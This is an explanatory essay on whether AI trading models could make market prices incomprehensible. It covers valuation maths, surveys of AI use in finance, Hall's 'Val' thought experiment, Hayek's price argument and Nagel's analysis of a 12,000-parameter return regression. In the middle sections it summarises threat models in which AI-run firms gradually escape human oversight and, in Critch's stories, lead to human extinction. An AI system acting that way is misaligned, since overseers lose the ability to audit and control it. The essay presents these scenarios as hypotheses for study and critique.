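# Can AI-driven markets set prices that no human understands, and how could they be overseen?

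## What a valuation is and what it means to understand one

A valuation is an estimate of what an asset or good is worth. People make valuations whenever they buy a house, a share or a cargo of wheat, and computer programs now make many too. Some of these programs are trained models, which turn inputs into an estimate using a rule that an automatic procedure fitted to past data, rather than one a programmer wrote. In some markets the programs also act on their estimates, placing and cancelling orders far faster than a person could. This raises the question of whether a market could arrive at prices that nobody can explain. Jonathan Hall, who served on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, built a thought experiment around that possibility. Whether it could really happen depends on what goes into a valuation and what a person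 would have to know to understand one.

### Fundamental value

A valuation of a share or bond usually estimates its fundamental value, which is the value today of the payments that people expect it to make. Money that arrives later is worth less than money in hand. An investor who wants a return of 8% a year will pay at most 92.59 now (100 divided by 1.08) for a payment of 100 next year, because 92.59 grows to 100 at that rate. For a payment two years away, the investor divides by 1.08 twice, and so on.

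Suppose a share will pay D next year, and that the payment then grows at a rate g every year for ever. If investors require a return of r, the fundamental value is the sum

P = D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

Each term is the one before it multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r). As long as g is smaller than r the terms shrink, and the endless sum has a finite total:

P = D/(r − g)

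This is the constant-growth formula, also known as the Gordon growth model. P stands for price, on the assumption that the share trades at its fundamental value. With D = 5, r = 8% and g = 3%, the price is 5/0.05 = 100. If investors come to believe that the payments will grow at 4% instead, the price rises to 5/0.04 = 125, so a change of one percentage point in one belief raises the price by 25%.

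The formula is this sensitive because it divides by a small difference between two larger numbers. In the first case, payments after the tenth year make up about 62 of the 100, so most of the valuation also depends on events that nobody will be able to check for a decade.

An observer who sees only that the price rose from 100 to 125 cannot tell which of the investors' beliefs changed. They may have raised their growth forecast to 4%, but the formula also gives 125 if growth stays at 3% and the required return falls to 7%, or if both rates stay the same and investors now expect a first payment of 6.25. Combinations of these changes would fit just as well. The investors in this example are human and their formula fits on one line, so some of the obscurity that people fear from machines comes from valuation itself.

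### From valuations to a price

A price is the amount at which a trade takes place, which is different from a valuation. An exchange keeps traders' orders that it cannot yet match in a list called the order book. Suppose buyers are bidding 99 for 200 shares and 98 for another 500, while sellers are asking 101 for 100 shares and 102 for another 400. Nothing trades, because the best bid is 2 below the best offer. Then a pension fund sends an order to buy 300 shares at the best available prices. The exchange fills it with 100 shares at 101 and 200 at 102, so the latest price is 102.

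Perhaps nobody in this example thinks the share is worth 102. The fund may be investing the month's contributions without any view of the company, and the seller at 102 may have valued the share at 100 and added a margin. Similarly, a fund whose investors want their money back has to sell, even at a price its managers consider absurd. *Intelligent financial system* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024) describes finance as a process that gathers dispersed information into price signals. Prices also reflect obligations and deadlines, so a person could understand every valuation in a market and still not understand the price. Conversely, one participant's valuation may be impossible to understand without making the price any harder to understand, if that participant trades little or if others stand ready to trade against it.

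### Trained models and trading agents

The first trading programs followed rules that people had written, such as "if this happens, sell". Aldasoro and colleagues point out that these systems had few parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and were generally easy to interpret, but were rigid. In machine learning, a programmer chooses only the general form of the model, and a training procedure sets the parameters. To value houses, for example, the programmer might choose floor area times one number plus age times another, and training would adjust the two numbers until the estimates came close to past sale prices. Anyone can read a model with two parameters, but a neural network can have millions or many more. It consists of layers of such weighted sums, each passing its results through a simple function to the next layer. With enough parameters, it can approximate almost any regular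 relation between inputs and outputs, which makes it useful but also makes its parameters hard to read.

Finance also uses trained models other than neural networks. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that gradient boosting was the most common type of model, with 32% of reported uses. Gradient boosting adds up a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The sum of several hundred trees is hard to follow, even though each tree is easy to follow on its own.

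A trading agent is an AI system that chooses and places trades itself, within limits that people set. The term covers two kinds of system. The older kind, long used in high-frequency trading, makes very short-term forecasts with a numerical model and places orders automatically. The newer kind is built around a large language model, the sort of system behind chatbots. In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) divide the newer kind into four parts: perception takes in prices, news and charts; memory stores earlier episodes; reasoning proposes a decision; and execution turns the decision into orders, whose results feed into the next round. They found 80 studies up to September 2026 that tested such a system on its own trading decisions. Most of these systems were research prototypes that did not trade firms' money. Only 47 of the 80 studies explicitly included transaction costs,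 so the profits reported in this literature should be treated with some caution.

### Following the rule, knowing the reasons, verifying the result

People who say that they understand a valuation may mean any of three things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

People who say they understand a valuation may mean that they can follow the rule that produced it. To follow a rule in any useful sense, they must grasp it well enough to say roughly what it would give for other inputs. The constant-growth formula easily passes this test. A neural network does not, even though someone with its parameters and several lifetimes could reproduce its output by doing every multiplication by hand.

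Or they may mean that they know the reasons for this particular output, for example that the estimate rose from 100 to 125 because the growth forecast went up, and not because the required return fell. Someone can know the rule perfectly without knowing these reasons, like the observer above. The reverse is also possible. An experienced house buyer may be told, correctly, that an estimate is low because of damp in the cellar, but have no idea how the surveyor's software combines damp with other factors.

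The remaining possibility is verification, which means checking that a valuation is right without following how it was reached. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone given 89 and 97 can confirm the answer by multiplying them. Some valuations can be checked almost as well. When a model forecasts the price of a share ten seconds ahead, its owner can score thousands of forecasts a day and soon learn how accurate they are on average. This check is weaker than the one on the primes because it doesn't establish that any single forecast is right, and the model's past accuracy may stop being a guide when the market changes. The score also measures only how well the model forecasts prices, so a model can score well by correctly predicting that other traders will overpay, without providing any information about fundamental value. A growth rate that is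 supposed to hold forever can't be scored this way, so nobody can verify the formula's valuations in good time, even though the formula is easy to follow.

Official usage does not always separate knowing a system's reasons from verifying its behaviour. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a workshop of industry and regulators that took an "outcomes-based definition" of explainability for generative AI (systems that produce text and other content), centred on understanding decisions and on whether systems behave as they should. Understanding a decision means knowing the reasons for it, while confirming that a system behaves properly is closer to verification, which a firm might manage by testing alone. Because the definition includes both, it leaves open which one a firm must show its supervisor.

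### Secrecy, lack of training and scale

Whether someone understands a valuation depends on who they are and what prevents them from understanding it. In *How the machine 'thinks'*, Burrell (2016) distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or state. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code even when it is open to inspection. The third is the learning systems themselves, which have so many inputs and parameters, adjusted for accuracy rather than legibility, that even a specialist with full access may be unable to say why a system produced a given output.

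The same trading model can be opaque in three ways at once. Rivals cannot see it because the firm keeps it secret. The firm's directors could see it, but few of them could make sense of the code. The engineer who trained it has both access and skill, but may still be unable to explain why it raised its estimate of a futures contract at 10:14 this morning. A supervisor with legal powers can order the firm to disclose the model, and the firm can hire or train people who read code. Neither step helps the engineer explain the estimate. The fear of incomprehensible prices is about this third kind of opacity, which remains even with full access to the model.

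In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 46% of firms using or planning to use AI reported only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used, against 34% that claimed complete understanding. The Bank of England attributed this largely to models bought from outside suppliers, which firms understood less well than those they had built themselves. In Burrell's terms, much of this partial understanding is therefore probably due to secrecy, or at least missing access, rather than scale.

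The fourth survey in the series, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), supports the same conclusion. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had developed internally, but only 24% did so for third-party systems. For the most important third-party systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contract terms, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). These figures measure something different from the 46%, so they don't show a trend from it. They are also self-reported. A bank that claims deep technical understanding of its own model may well know the architecture, the data and the test results, yet be no better able than the engineer above to explain a single output. In 2024, 81% of the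 firms using AI applied some explanation method, most often a ranking of the inputs by importance or Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs, but this figure doesn't show how much understanding the methods provide.

### How far AI sets prices today

The strongest evidence that trained models help set actual prices dates from 2023, when the Dutch markets authority, the AFM, examined four major proprietary traders, firms that trade with their own money. According to the AFM's *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*, between 80% and 100% of these firms' algorithms for liquid, standardised instruments such as shares and futures relied on machine learning. The models continuously predicted the instrument's value, and the algorithms changed or cancelled orders based on those predictions. "Value" here presumably means the price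 in the near future rather than fundamental value, but the prediction is still a valuation by a trained model, and the algorithms act on it without a person in between. The AFM's full report, *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, lists explainability among the risks, alongside market manipulation.

Later surveys are broader and contain less about trading. The AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026) covers 323 institutions, of which 53% used AI or aimed to within a year. Most used it to analyse data and process information; proprietary traders also used it to predict prices. In the British survey of October 2026, 86% of 196 respondents used AI, up from 75% in 2024, though Legal 500 warns that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions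 that people made and carried out. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin reports that fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to take high-impact decisions such as executing trades, even counting planned deployments.

Headline figures on the use of AI agents can be misleading here. The Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* cites a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance for the claim that 52% of finance firms are "already using agentic AI". The law firm Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* describes the centre's findings more cautiously, saying that over half of firms are experimenting and around 21% have got beyond the pilot stage. Neither figure is specific to trading.

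Traders expect to stay in work for a while, because AI agents might go rogue and because human relationships matter in the business, St. Clair (2026) reported that November in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*. They have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but public trials lend it some support. In Alpha Arena, a contest described in Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*, eight leading AI models each received $10,000 in each of four competitions and traded American technology shares for two weeks. Together they lost about a third of the money, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Two-week contests prove little about skill, and newer models may do better. The differences in behaviour are more informative than the losses. Given the same prompt, xAI's Grok placed 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen 1,418,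 so a firm that chose one of these models would also be choosing trading behaviour it had not specified. Private investors are already running such agents. One of them told the Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) that he repeatedly had to override his agent because it kept returning to large, safe companies.

As of 2026, language-model agents set few prices, as far as anyone can tell, but older and narrower trained models already guided most of the algorithms at the Dutch firms in 2023. None of these surveys reports a share of trading volume, which would be much more useful than a count of firms. A few fast traders can place a large part of the orders in a liquid market, and 87 of the 118 respondents to the 2024 British survey were banks or insurers.

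AI was adopted first in high-frequency trading because, as Aldasoro and colleagues note, it has the advantage over people where data are plentiful and digital and feedback comes fast. Those conditions also let an owner verify a model by its record without understanding its rule. The same economists expect that autonomous systems may eventually gain an edge in slower markets, such as bonds. Feedback there takes months or years, so a firm using a model's valuations would have to trust them long before the model's record could confirm them.

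## The fear of incomprehensible prices and the economists' reply

In May 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told a conference of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, that perhaps 1% of people really understand the financial system. He then asked what would happen if AI made finance so complicated that the number fell to zero. The Sociable's *AI in the financial system could spell ‘the end of democracy’* (2024) reports that he expected AI to devise financial instruments no human would have imagined, leaving presidents and central bankers as lost as everyone else. His main worry was that voters in a democracy could not debate economic decisions, or hold anyone to account for them, if nobody understood them.

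He had described a more concrete scenario to The Guardian in November 2023, in which AI creates financial instruments far more complex than the collateralised debt obligations behind the 2007–08 crisis, and when the next crisis comes, nobody can tell what is happening. He called that risk catastrophic but not, by itself, a threat to human survival.

The 1% was a guess, and Harari did not say what these people understand. None of them could explain every price in even one busy market, so presumably he meant that they know how the parts of the system fit together and where to look when one fails. The fear is easier to assess when it is narrowed to one model and one price.

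### Error or information

Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, starts from a well-known failure of image recognition. Researchers found in 2014 that changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for people to notice could make a neural network classify a panda as a gibbon with great confidence. Hall asks whether a tiny change in market prices, accidental or malicious, could similarly flip a trading model from "buy" to "strong sell".

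Anyone who doubts the gibbon label can look at the photograph, but a trader who doubts the "strong sell" has nothing comparable to check. The model may have made the same kind of mistake, or it may have found real information in a price pattern too intricate for people to read, and Hall thinks a human would find it extremely difficult to know which. If the trader overrides a correct signal, the firm loses the profit it built the model to earn, and if she follows a mistaken one, she sells a sound asset for no reason.

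A record of past signals helps only a little. If the price fell after 70 of the model's last 100 sudden reversals, the trader still can't tell whether it will fall after today's. The model may also have caused some of those 70 falls, since heavy selling pushes a price down even without a good reason to sell.

### Why money would move to Val

Hall imagines a program called Val to show how such models might come to dominate a market. Val does the work of a value trader, looking for information about an asset's fundamentals that the price does not yet reflect. Hall contrasts this with flow analysis, which tries to predict what other traders will buy or sell and can push a price further from fundamental value.

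Val's developers first train it on past price changes and all machine-readable fundamental data, until it works as a simulation of the market. They then make it take account of its own risk, profits and losses, and set limits at which it must stop trading. Finally, they may tune it with human feedback, in which an evaluator repeatedly chooses the better of two behaviours and training shifts the model towards those choices. This is useful because people find it hard to write down exactly what they want from a trader. But Hall points out that nobody knows the resulting reward function, which is the measure of success the model ends up optimising. The firm would then own a trader whose valuations and aims were both hard to understand.

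Val would have an edge because it could process far more data than a human trader and adjust prices faster. Investors move money to whoever earns the best returns, so if Val outperformed the human value traders, they would lose their capital and leave the market. Hall calls this process autocatalytic, meaning that it feeds itself. He saw it happen in the fastest kinds of trading. As a young trader, he would prepare several trades before the release of the US employment figures, then rush to execute the one that fitted the news. He says no sensible person now expects to make a steady profit that way.

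In this scenario, the market can become incomprehensible without anyone choosing that outcome. Each investor only has to prefer a better track record, which is much easier to understand than the method behind it.

Hall presented Val as a possibility, and the models in use at the time were far simpler. He notes that the Dutch proprietary traders the AFM examined in 2023 relied mostly on linear and logistic regression, which are little more than weighted sums of the inputs. The traders gave these models data on recent trends, volatility and the state of the order book, but not on fundamentals.

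### From one price to the whole economy

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply a similar competitive argument to the whole economy. They argue that the economy broadly serves people today because it depends on their spending and labour. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Firms that keep strict human oversight would lose ground to firms that let AI systems decide on investments and suppliers. As human work and judgment came to matter less, people would have less influence over what the economy produces. In the more extreme scenario, financial markets move too fast for people to take part in, and the economy becomes too complex for anyone to regulate effectively. In this account, prices become incomprehensible late in the process, and people begin to lose influence earlier, when they may still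 understand what is happening.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who once worked as an algorithmic stock trader, told two versions of a related story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), both ending in human extinction. In the first, companies adopt software that manages staff and recommends business decisions, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, in what he calls a production web, and switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow. Auditors learn little because the usual paper trail is gone, and even the companies' boards cannot tell whether the companies still serve people. In the second, the banks keep up by automating themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules grow faster and the stricter ones give way.

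One objection is that software working faithfully for a company's owners would tell them what it was doing if they asked. The story therefore requires nearly all boards to stop asking because asking slows their companies down. That is conceivable, but Critch assumes it more than he argues for it.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, distinguish the cost of automating a task from the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automation falls as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verification does not fall as quickly, because it depends on human time and on how long the outcome takes to appear. They argue that AI spread first where a person can check the output in seconds, as with chat, images and short pieces of code. The danger lies in tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Skipping verification of these tasks can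 be rational for a firm, because it keeps the gain while others bear part of the risk. Checking one AI system with another may only create false confidence, because both may miss the same errors.

### Hayek's tin

These arguments tend to assume that somebody understood prices before AI began setting them, and that markets worked better as a result. The economists' reply long predates AI. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that prices are useful because people can act on them without knowing what caused them.

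Suppose a new use for tin appears, or a source of tin disappears. The people who know of the change bid up the price. A can manufacturer on another continent sees only that tin costs more, so he uses less of it or switches to a substitute. This raises demand for the substitute, then for the substitutes of that substitute, and so on through the economy. Tens of thousands of people use tin more sparingly, although perhaps only a handful know the cause and nobody has given an order. Hayek compared the users to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials, and thought it very significant that they need not know whether demand rose or supply fell.

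He also argued that a better-informed authority could not replace this arrangement. Much useful knowledge is about particular times and places, such as knowing that a machine is idle, that a ship is half empty, or that a surplus stock could cover an interruption of supplies. Many people each hold a little of this knowledge, and much of it is lost when someone combines it into statistics for a central office. No one person can hold it all, but all of it can affect prices through the trades of the people who have it.

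The reply is strong when applied to AI. Hayek saw a market whose prices no single person could explain, and he called it a marvel. If only 1% of people understand finance today, the other 99% already rely on prices they can't explain, and they mostly get by. Requiring prices to stay within human understanding would exclude any information that people can't follow. If Val detected a tin shortage from signs that no analyst could read, its trades would help the can manufacturer, who still wouldn't need an explanation.

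### Shiller's doubts

Robert Shiller, a Nobel laureate in economics, doubted that machines would ever get that far. In *What is the financial singularity, and will it ever happen?* (2015), he imagined a state in which computer programs have worked out what drives markets and people would do best to leave all investment decisions to them. He thought real markets were nowhere close. Professional investors hardly ever talked about optimal forecasts of distant profits, and the Chinese stock market had just plunged amid reports of people trading on hunches and superstition. He thought that stories drive markets, and that even investors who think a story is crazy must take into account those who believe it. He expected human judgment to drive financial markets "for the rest of our lives and beyond".

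That forecast has been fairly accurate for long-term valuations, as far as surveys of AI use can show, but less accurate at the shortest horizons, where programs already change orders on their own. But Shiller mainly argues against the idea of perfect prices, and a model could take over price-setting without making prices perfect. It would have to earn more than the people it competes with, which it could do by predicting how they will react to the next story.

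### When nobody can explain the bid

In Hayek's example, the users of tin did not know why its price had risen, but other people each knew part of the reason. The owner of a flooded mine knew about the flood, the smelter knew that the mine had stopped delivering, and the can manufacturer knew that the smelter was charging more. Each could explain his own bid, so an investigator could in principle have traced the price back to the mine by questioning them in turn. If models made all the bids and none of their owners could explain them, the price might be just as good, but the investigator could not trace it past the first trader.

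Human traders can't always explain themselves either. Hayek stressed that people constantly use rules whose meaning they do not understand, and many of Shiller's seemingly rational investors turned out to hold crazy theories. Still, other people can check a trader's reason, even a bad one. If a trader says she bought tin because a mine flooded, someone can call the mine to find out whether it did.

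Hall's speech illustrates the value of such checking. The hedge fund LTCM, whose founders included Nobel laureates, almost collapsed in 1998, which shows that being able to explain a model does not prevent disaster. But people could afterwards see that the fund's risk calculations had left out data going back to the violent market of 1987. Other firms could correct that fault, but they would find it much harder to learn from a model whose error nobody could locate.

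Hayek's tin users can ignore why the price rose because both causes he considered, a new demand for tin and a lost supply, make tin scarcer, so the right response to either is to use less. A deeper difficulty is that the price could also rise because of a model's error, in which case users should carry on as before. A manufacturer who saves tin because a program misread a pattern is wasting his effort. Hall's problem is that people may be unable to tell such an error from real scarcity, so they can safely ignore why a price moved only if something keeps the errors small.

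Unsold metal helps correct errors in the price of tin. If the price is too high, users buy less than the mines produce, stock piles up in warehouses, and sellers cut the price, even if nobody understands the error. When a model overestimates a company's profits in the 2040s, no similar surplus builds up, and the actual profits won't be known until then. Hayek's reply is therefore much more convincing for goods that people use up than for assets whose value depends on profits decades ahead.

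The economists' reply also relies on a market of many traders who know different things. If one type of model attracted most of the capital, the market would begin to resemble the central planning office that Hayek argued against, and would miss any information that nobody had turned into data the model could read. Hall suggests that the limits of individual traders made the human market more resilient by adding diversity. He expects neural networks to make trading more uniform over the medium term, though he calls this an intuition and accepts that Val and similar systems might prove as varied as people.

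There is some evidence that markets are calmer after price moves that people can explain. In *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps*, Baker, Bloom and colleagues (2021) used next-day newspaper accounts to classify large daily jumps in share prices by their cause and by how clear that cause was. Prices tended to swing less after jumps with clearer causes. A 2025 revision extended the analysis to 19 national markets. The link does not show that explanations calm a market, since a confusing event may both puzzle journalists and keep prices moving. Clarity also trended upwards over the past century, so journalists had not been finding large jumps harder to explain before language models arrived.

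### Who would pay to check prices

Pricing errors in financial markets stay small largely because some people profit from finding and correcting them. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz argued that some error must remain. If prices already reflected all information, anyone who spent money on research would earn nothing extra from it. Nobody would then do research, so prices could not reflect what it might have found. They concluded that the market settles at "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", where prices reflect only part of what informed traders know and the remaining error is just large enough to pay for the work of finding it.

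Suppose the errors in a market's prices are worth 12 million a year to the firms that find them, these firms share the sum equally, and checking prices costs each of them 2 million. (In reality, the total would shrink as more firms checked.) With three firms checking, each takes 4 million, so others join. With six, each takes 2 million and just covers its costs, so no more join. If checking cost 6 million, only two firms could cover their costs, and prices would be less accurate. At 13 million, even a single firm would lose money, so none would check.

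A firm can check Val in this sense without understanding it. The firm can estimate the company's value for itself and trade against Val when the two estimates differ. If Val drove most of the checkers out, its errors would grow and become more profitable to find, which should draw some checkers back. This is probably the best economic answer to Hall's fear.

It works only if the checkers can stay in business. They need capital, but investors in Hall's story withdraw it from people with weaker recent results. They also have to survive until the price moves toward their estimate, and in the meantime flow traders who expect further selling may push an underpriced asset even lower. Someone must also still know how to value a company without Val. Catalini and colleagues warn that such expertise may run out, because people acquire it through the routine junior work that AI takes over.

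Shiller thought that the paradox would matter less if computers directed all investment decisions, since even a tiny profit would cover the cost of running them. In *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*, a paper from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, Simonian (2026) argues that language models can now search filings, news and other data for patterns at almost no cost, and that the expensive part is finding out which patterns are real. In his example, an investor tests 10,000 possible signals at the 5% significance level, a common standard that a worthless signal passes one time in twenty. Even if none had any value, about 500 would pass.

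An investor should expect those 500 false signals only without a correction for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy, divides the 5% threshold by 10,000, so a worthless signal passes only once in 200,000 tests and most searches should produce no false signals. But a test that strict also rejects many real signals that are weak, as real signals in finance tend to be. Checking signals therefore still takes a lot of work, and it also makes investors miss real opportunities.

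When several traders find the same false pattern and trade on it, they move the price themselves, which makes the pattern look real for a while. Traders who pay for careful checks earn their return by avoiding these trades. Simonian argues that the market settles where a little more checking would cost as much as it gained. He also imagines a more extreme future in which models predict returns only from the behaviour of other models. Prices, the dials that Hayek's engineer watches, would then reflect what other models were doing rather than the state of the underlying businesses.

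Simonian raises a serious doubt about his own equilibrium, which requires that checking be possible, even if it is expensive. Developers keep updating language models, so the model behind a signal may change before enough results have come in to judge the signal. Traders can freeze a version and test it, but only on strategies whose results arrive before they replace the model. That works for a forecast of next week's price, but to test a valuation that rests on profits in the 2040s, a firm would have to keep trading on a 2026 model until then, long after its competitors had moved to newer ones.

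## How a trained model values an asset

An investor who doesn't want to wait until the 2040s to test a valuation can use a model that makes shorter-term forecasts. Many trained models forecast an asset's return over the next month, which is its price gain plus any payment, as a percentage of today's price. Such a forecast implies a valuation, and a very small network can show how.

### From a firm's characteristics to a valuation

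Suppose the network receives three scores for a firm: how cheap its shares are relative to its accounts, how much they rose over the past year, and how volatile their price is. A score of 0 is average, and 1 is one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) above average. One firm scores 1 for cheapness, 0.5 for its past rise and −1 for volatility.

The first layer computes two intermediate numbers:

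A = max(0, cheapness + past rise − 1) = max(0, 0.5) = 0.5

B = max(0, volatility − past rise) = max(0, −1.5) = 0

The last layer combines them into an expected return for the next month:

0.8% + 1.4% × A − 0.6% × B = 1.5%

If the share trades at 100, the network predicts that its owner will have 101.50 in a month. If investors require a return of 0.8% a month to hold a share this risky, that 101.50 is worth 101.50/1.008 = 100.69 today, so the network values the share at 0.69 more than its price. Most of the 101.50 is next month's share price, so the valuation is mainly a forecast of what other traders will pay.

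The max function replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the effect of one characteristic depend on another. If the firm's past rise had scored 1 instead of 0.5, the forecast would have been 2.2%. For an expensive firm with a cheapness score of −1, the same change leaves the forecast at 0.8%. A reader can find such dependencies in this example by trying a few inputs, but a large network has far too many combinations to try.

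Economists were slow to adopt models of this kind, partly because much simpler ones had performed so badly. According to *Algometrics* (2026), classical forecasts of the stock market's return struggled to beat simple baselines, as Welch and Goyal showed in 2008. Later work, including a 2020 study by Gu, Kelly and Xiu, returned to the question with data on large numbers of stocks and models that allow characteristics to interact. It also used regularisation, which penalises large parameters to keep the model from fitting noise in its data. Gu, Kelly and Xiu's networks had more than 30,000 parameters, according to *The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022). The gains may not have depended on the models' size, since *Algometrics* also cites work in which models built from decision trees did about as well as deep networks and were easier to interpret.

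### Twelve thousand parameters and twelve months

Statisticians traditionally distrusted models with many parameters because a model with enough of them can reproduce its training data perfectly, including the parts that were pure chance, and then forecast badly on new data. Kelly and colleagues quoted a standard textbook's advice to use "the smallest possible number of parameters" but argued that models with many parameters need not forecast badly.

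The same three economists, Malamud, Kelly and Zhou, made their full case in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (*Journal of Finance*, 2024). They claimed to prove that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations. They also reported that these larger models had worked on the US stock market. Their most extreme case used 12,000 parameters and only 12 monthly returns.

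The model starts from 15 predictors, such as the ratio of dividends to prices and the market's return in the previous month. To make a new feature, it multiplies each predictor by a random number, adds up the results, and takes the sine or cosine of twice the sum. Repeating this with fresh random numbers produces 12,000 features, known as random Fourier features. A regression then gives each feature a coefficient, and the forecast is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its coefficient. This is equivalent to a two-layer network in which the first layer is random and only the second is trained.

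With 12 returns and 12,000 coefficients, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the past returns perfectly. One way to choose among them, which economists call ridgeless regression, is to take the set with the smallest sum of squares. For example, if two coefficients must add up to 2, this method picks 1 and 1 (sum of squares 2) over 2 and 0 (sum of squares 4). The name comes from ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients and arrives at this same set as the penalty shrinks to zero.

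Each month the strategy fits the regression to the latest 12 returns and invests in the market in proportion to the forecast. Its information ratio was about 0.3, meaning that the return not explained by market exposure was about 0.3 times the volatility of that return. The discussion-paper version of *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* attributed much of the gain to a "remarkable ability to predict recessions".

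This result was surprising because economists had thought it would take decades of data to learn anything from predictors such as dividend ratios and interest rates, which change slowly, while monthly returns are extremely noisy. If the regression really learned from a single year of data, it used a pattern that people had missed for a century, and nobody could have identified that pattern by looking at the 12,000 coefficients.

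### The forecast as an average of past returns

Nagel (2025) showed in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* that the forecast has a much simpler form. Let r be the list of 12 past returns and Z a table whose 12 rows each contain the 12,000 features observed just before one of those returns. The coefficients b fit the past perfectly when Zb = r.

The smallest such b must be a combination of the 12 rows of Z. Any part of b at right angles to all of them would make b larger without improving the fit. So b = Z′a, where Z′ is Z with its rows and columns exchanged and a is a list of only 12 numbers. Substituting this into Zb = r gives ZZ′a = r, and therefore a = (ZZ′)⁻¹r. If z is the list of today's features, the forecast is

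z′b = z′Z′(ZZ′)⁻¹r = w′r, with w′ = z′Z′(ZZ′)⁻¹

The list w contains 12 weights, one for each past return. The forecast is therefore the sum of those returns, each multiplied by its weight, and its formula no longer includes the 12,000 coefficients. This holds for any regression of this kind with more features than observations.

The weights depend on the features only through products between pairs of months. With very many random Fourier features, suitably scaled, each product comes close to a known function of the original 15 predictors, called a Gaussian kernel:

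k = exp(−2d²)

Here d is the distance between the predictors in one month and those in the other. The kernel measures similarity. It equals 1 when the predictors are identical, about 0.61 at a distance of 0.5, and about 0.14 at a distance of 1. The forecast is then approximately

k′K⁻¹r

where k lists the similarity of each past month to today and K contains the similarities among the past months themselves. If the past months had nothing in common with one another, K would change nothing and the similarities would serve directly as weights. Otherwise it adjusts them for overlap, so that two nearly identical months do not count twice.

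Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that there are only three past months, with returns of +2%, −1% and +4% and weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The forecast is

0.5 × 2% + 0.2 × (−1%) + 0.3 × 4% = 2.0%

These weights add up to 1, but they don't have to. If the predictors had varied more, all three months would have looked less like today, and their weights would have been smaller. If the weights had been half as large, the forecast would have been 1.0%, and the strategy would have invested half as much.

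Over a long history, this method would sensibly give most weight to the months when dividends, interest rates and other predictors looked as they do today, even if those months were decades ago, and average the returns that followed. In a 12-month window, however, the most recent months usually look most like today, because the predictors change slowly. The regression therefore gives recent returns the most weight, which amounts to momentum, the old strategy of buying what has recently risen. The resulting strategy also invests less when the predictors are volatile. Nagel calls the combination volatility-timed momentum.

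The derivation has a small gap because the kernel formula does not strictly apply to rescaled features, and the original study rescaled every feature within each 12-month window. Nagel found that a slightly shifted version of the formula still reproduced the weight on the latest return with a correlation of 0.99 and the forecasts with a correlation of 0.93.

### Whether the regression learned anything

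Nagel then built a strategy simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. It gives the latest monthly return a weight of 12/78, the one before it 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, and divides the total by the recent variance of the predictors. If the large regression had captured a subtler pattern, it should have earned returns that this rule could not explain. Once Nagel controlled for the simple rule, about two thirds of the regression's abnormal return disappeared, and he could not distinguish the remaining third from luck.

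The simple rule also explains the supposed ability to predict recessions. Predictors tend to become more volatile as a recession approaches, which automatically reduces the weights and therefore the investment in shares.

A strategy can resemble momentum because the regression learned from the data that momentum works, or because it would produce momentum whatever the data contained. To separate these possibilities, Nagel altered the returns so that gains tended to precede losses. A regression that learned from its training data should have stopped following momentum or reversed it. In another test, he kept the real returns and randomly flipped the signs of the shocks to each predictor. This removed much of the predictors' information about future returns but preserved their persistence and changing volatility. The information ratios were as follows.

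| Data | 12,000 features | Kernel formula | Simple momentum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Artificial returns with reversals | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.43 |
| Predictors with scrambled shocks | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The regression kept following momentum when momentum lost money, and it did almost as well with scrambled predictors as with real ones. Both results suggest that it had learned little from the data. The loss with artificial returns is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it is safer to conclude that the regression failed to profit from reversals than that it would reliably lose from them. Scrambling also left some information in the predictors' volatility, as Nagel acknowledges.

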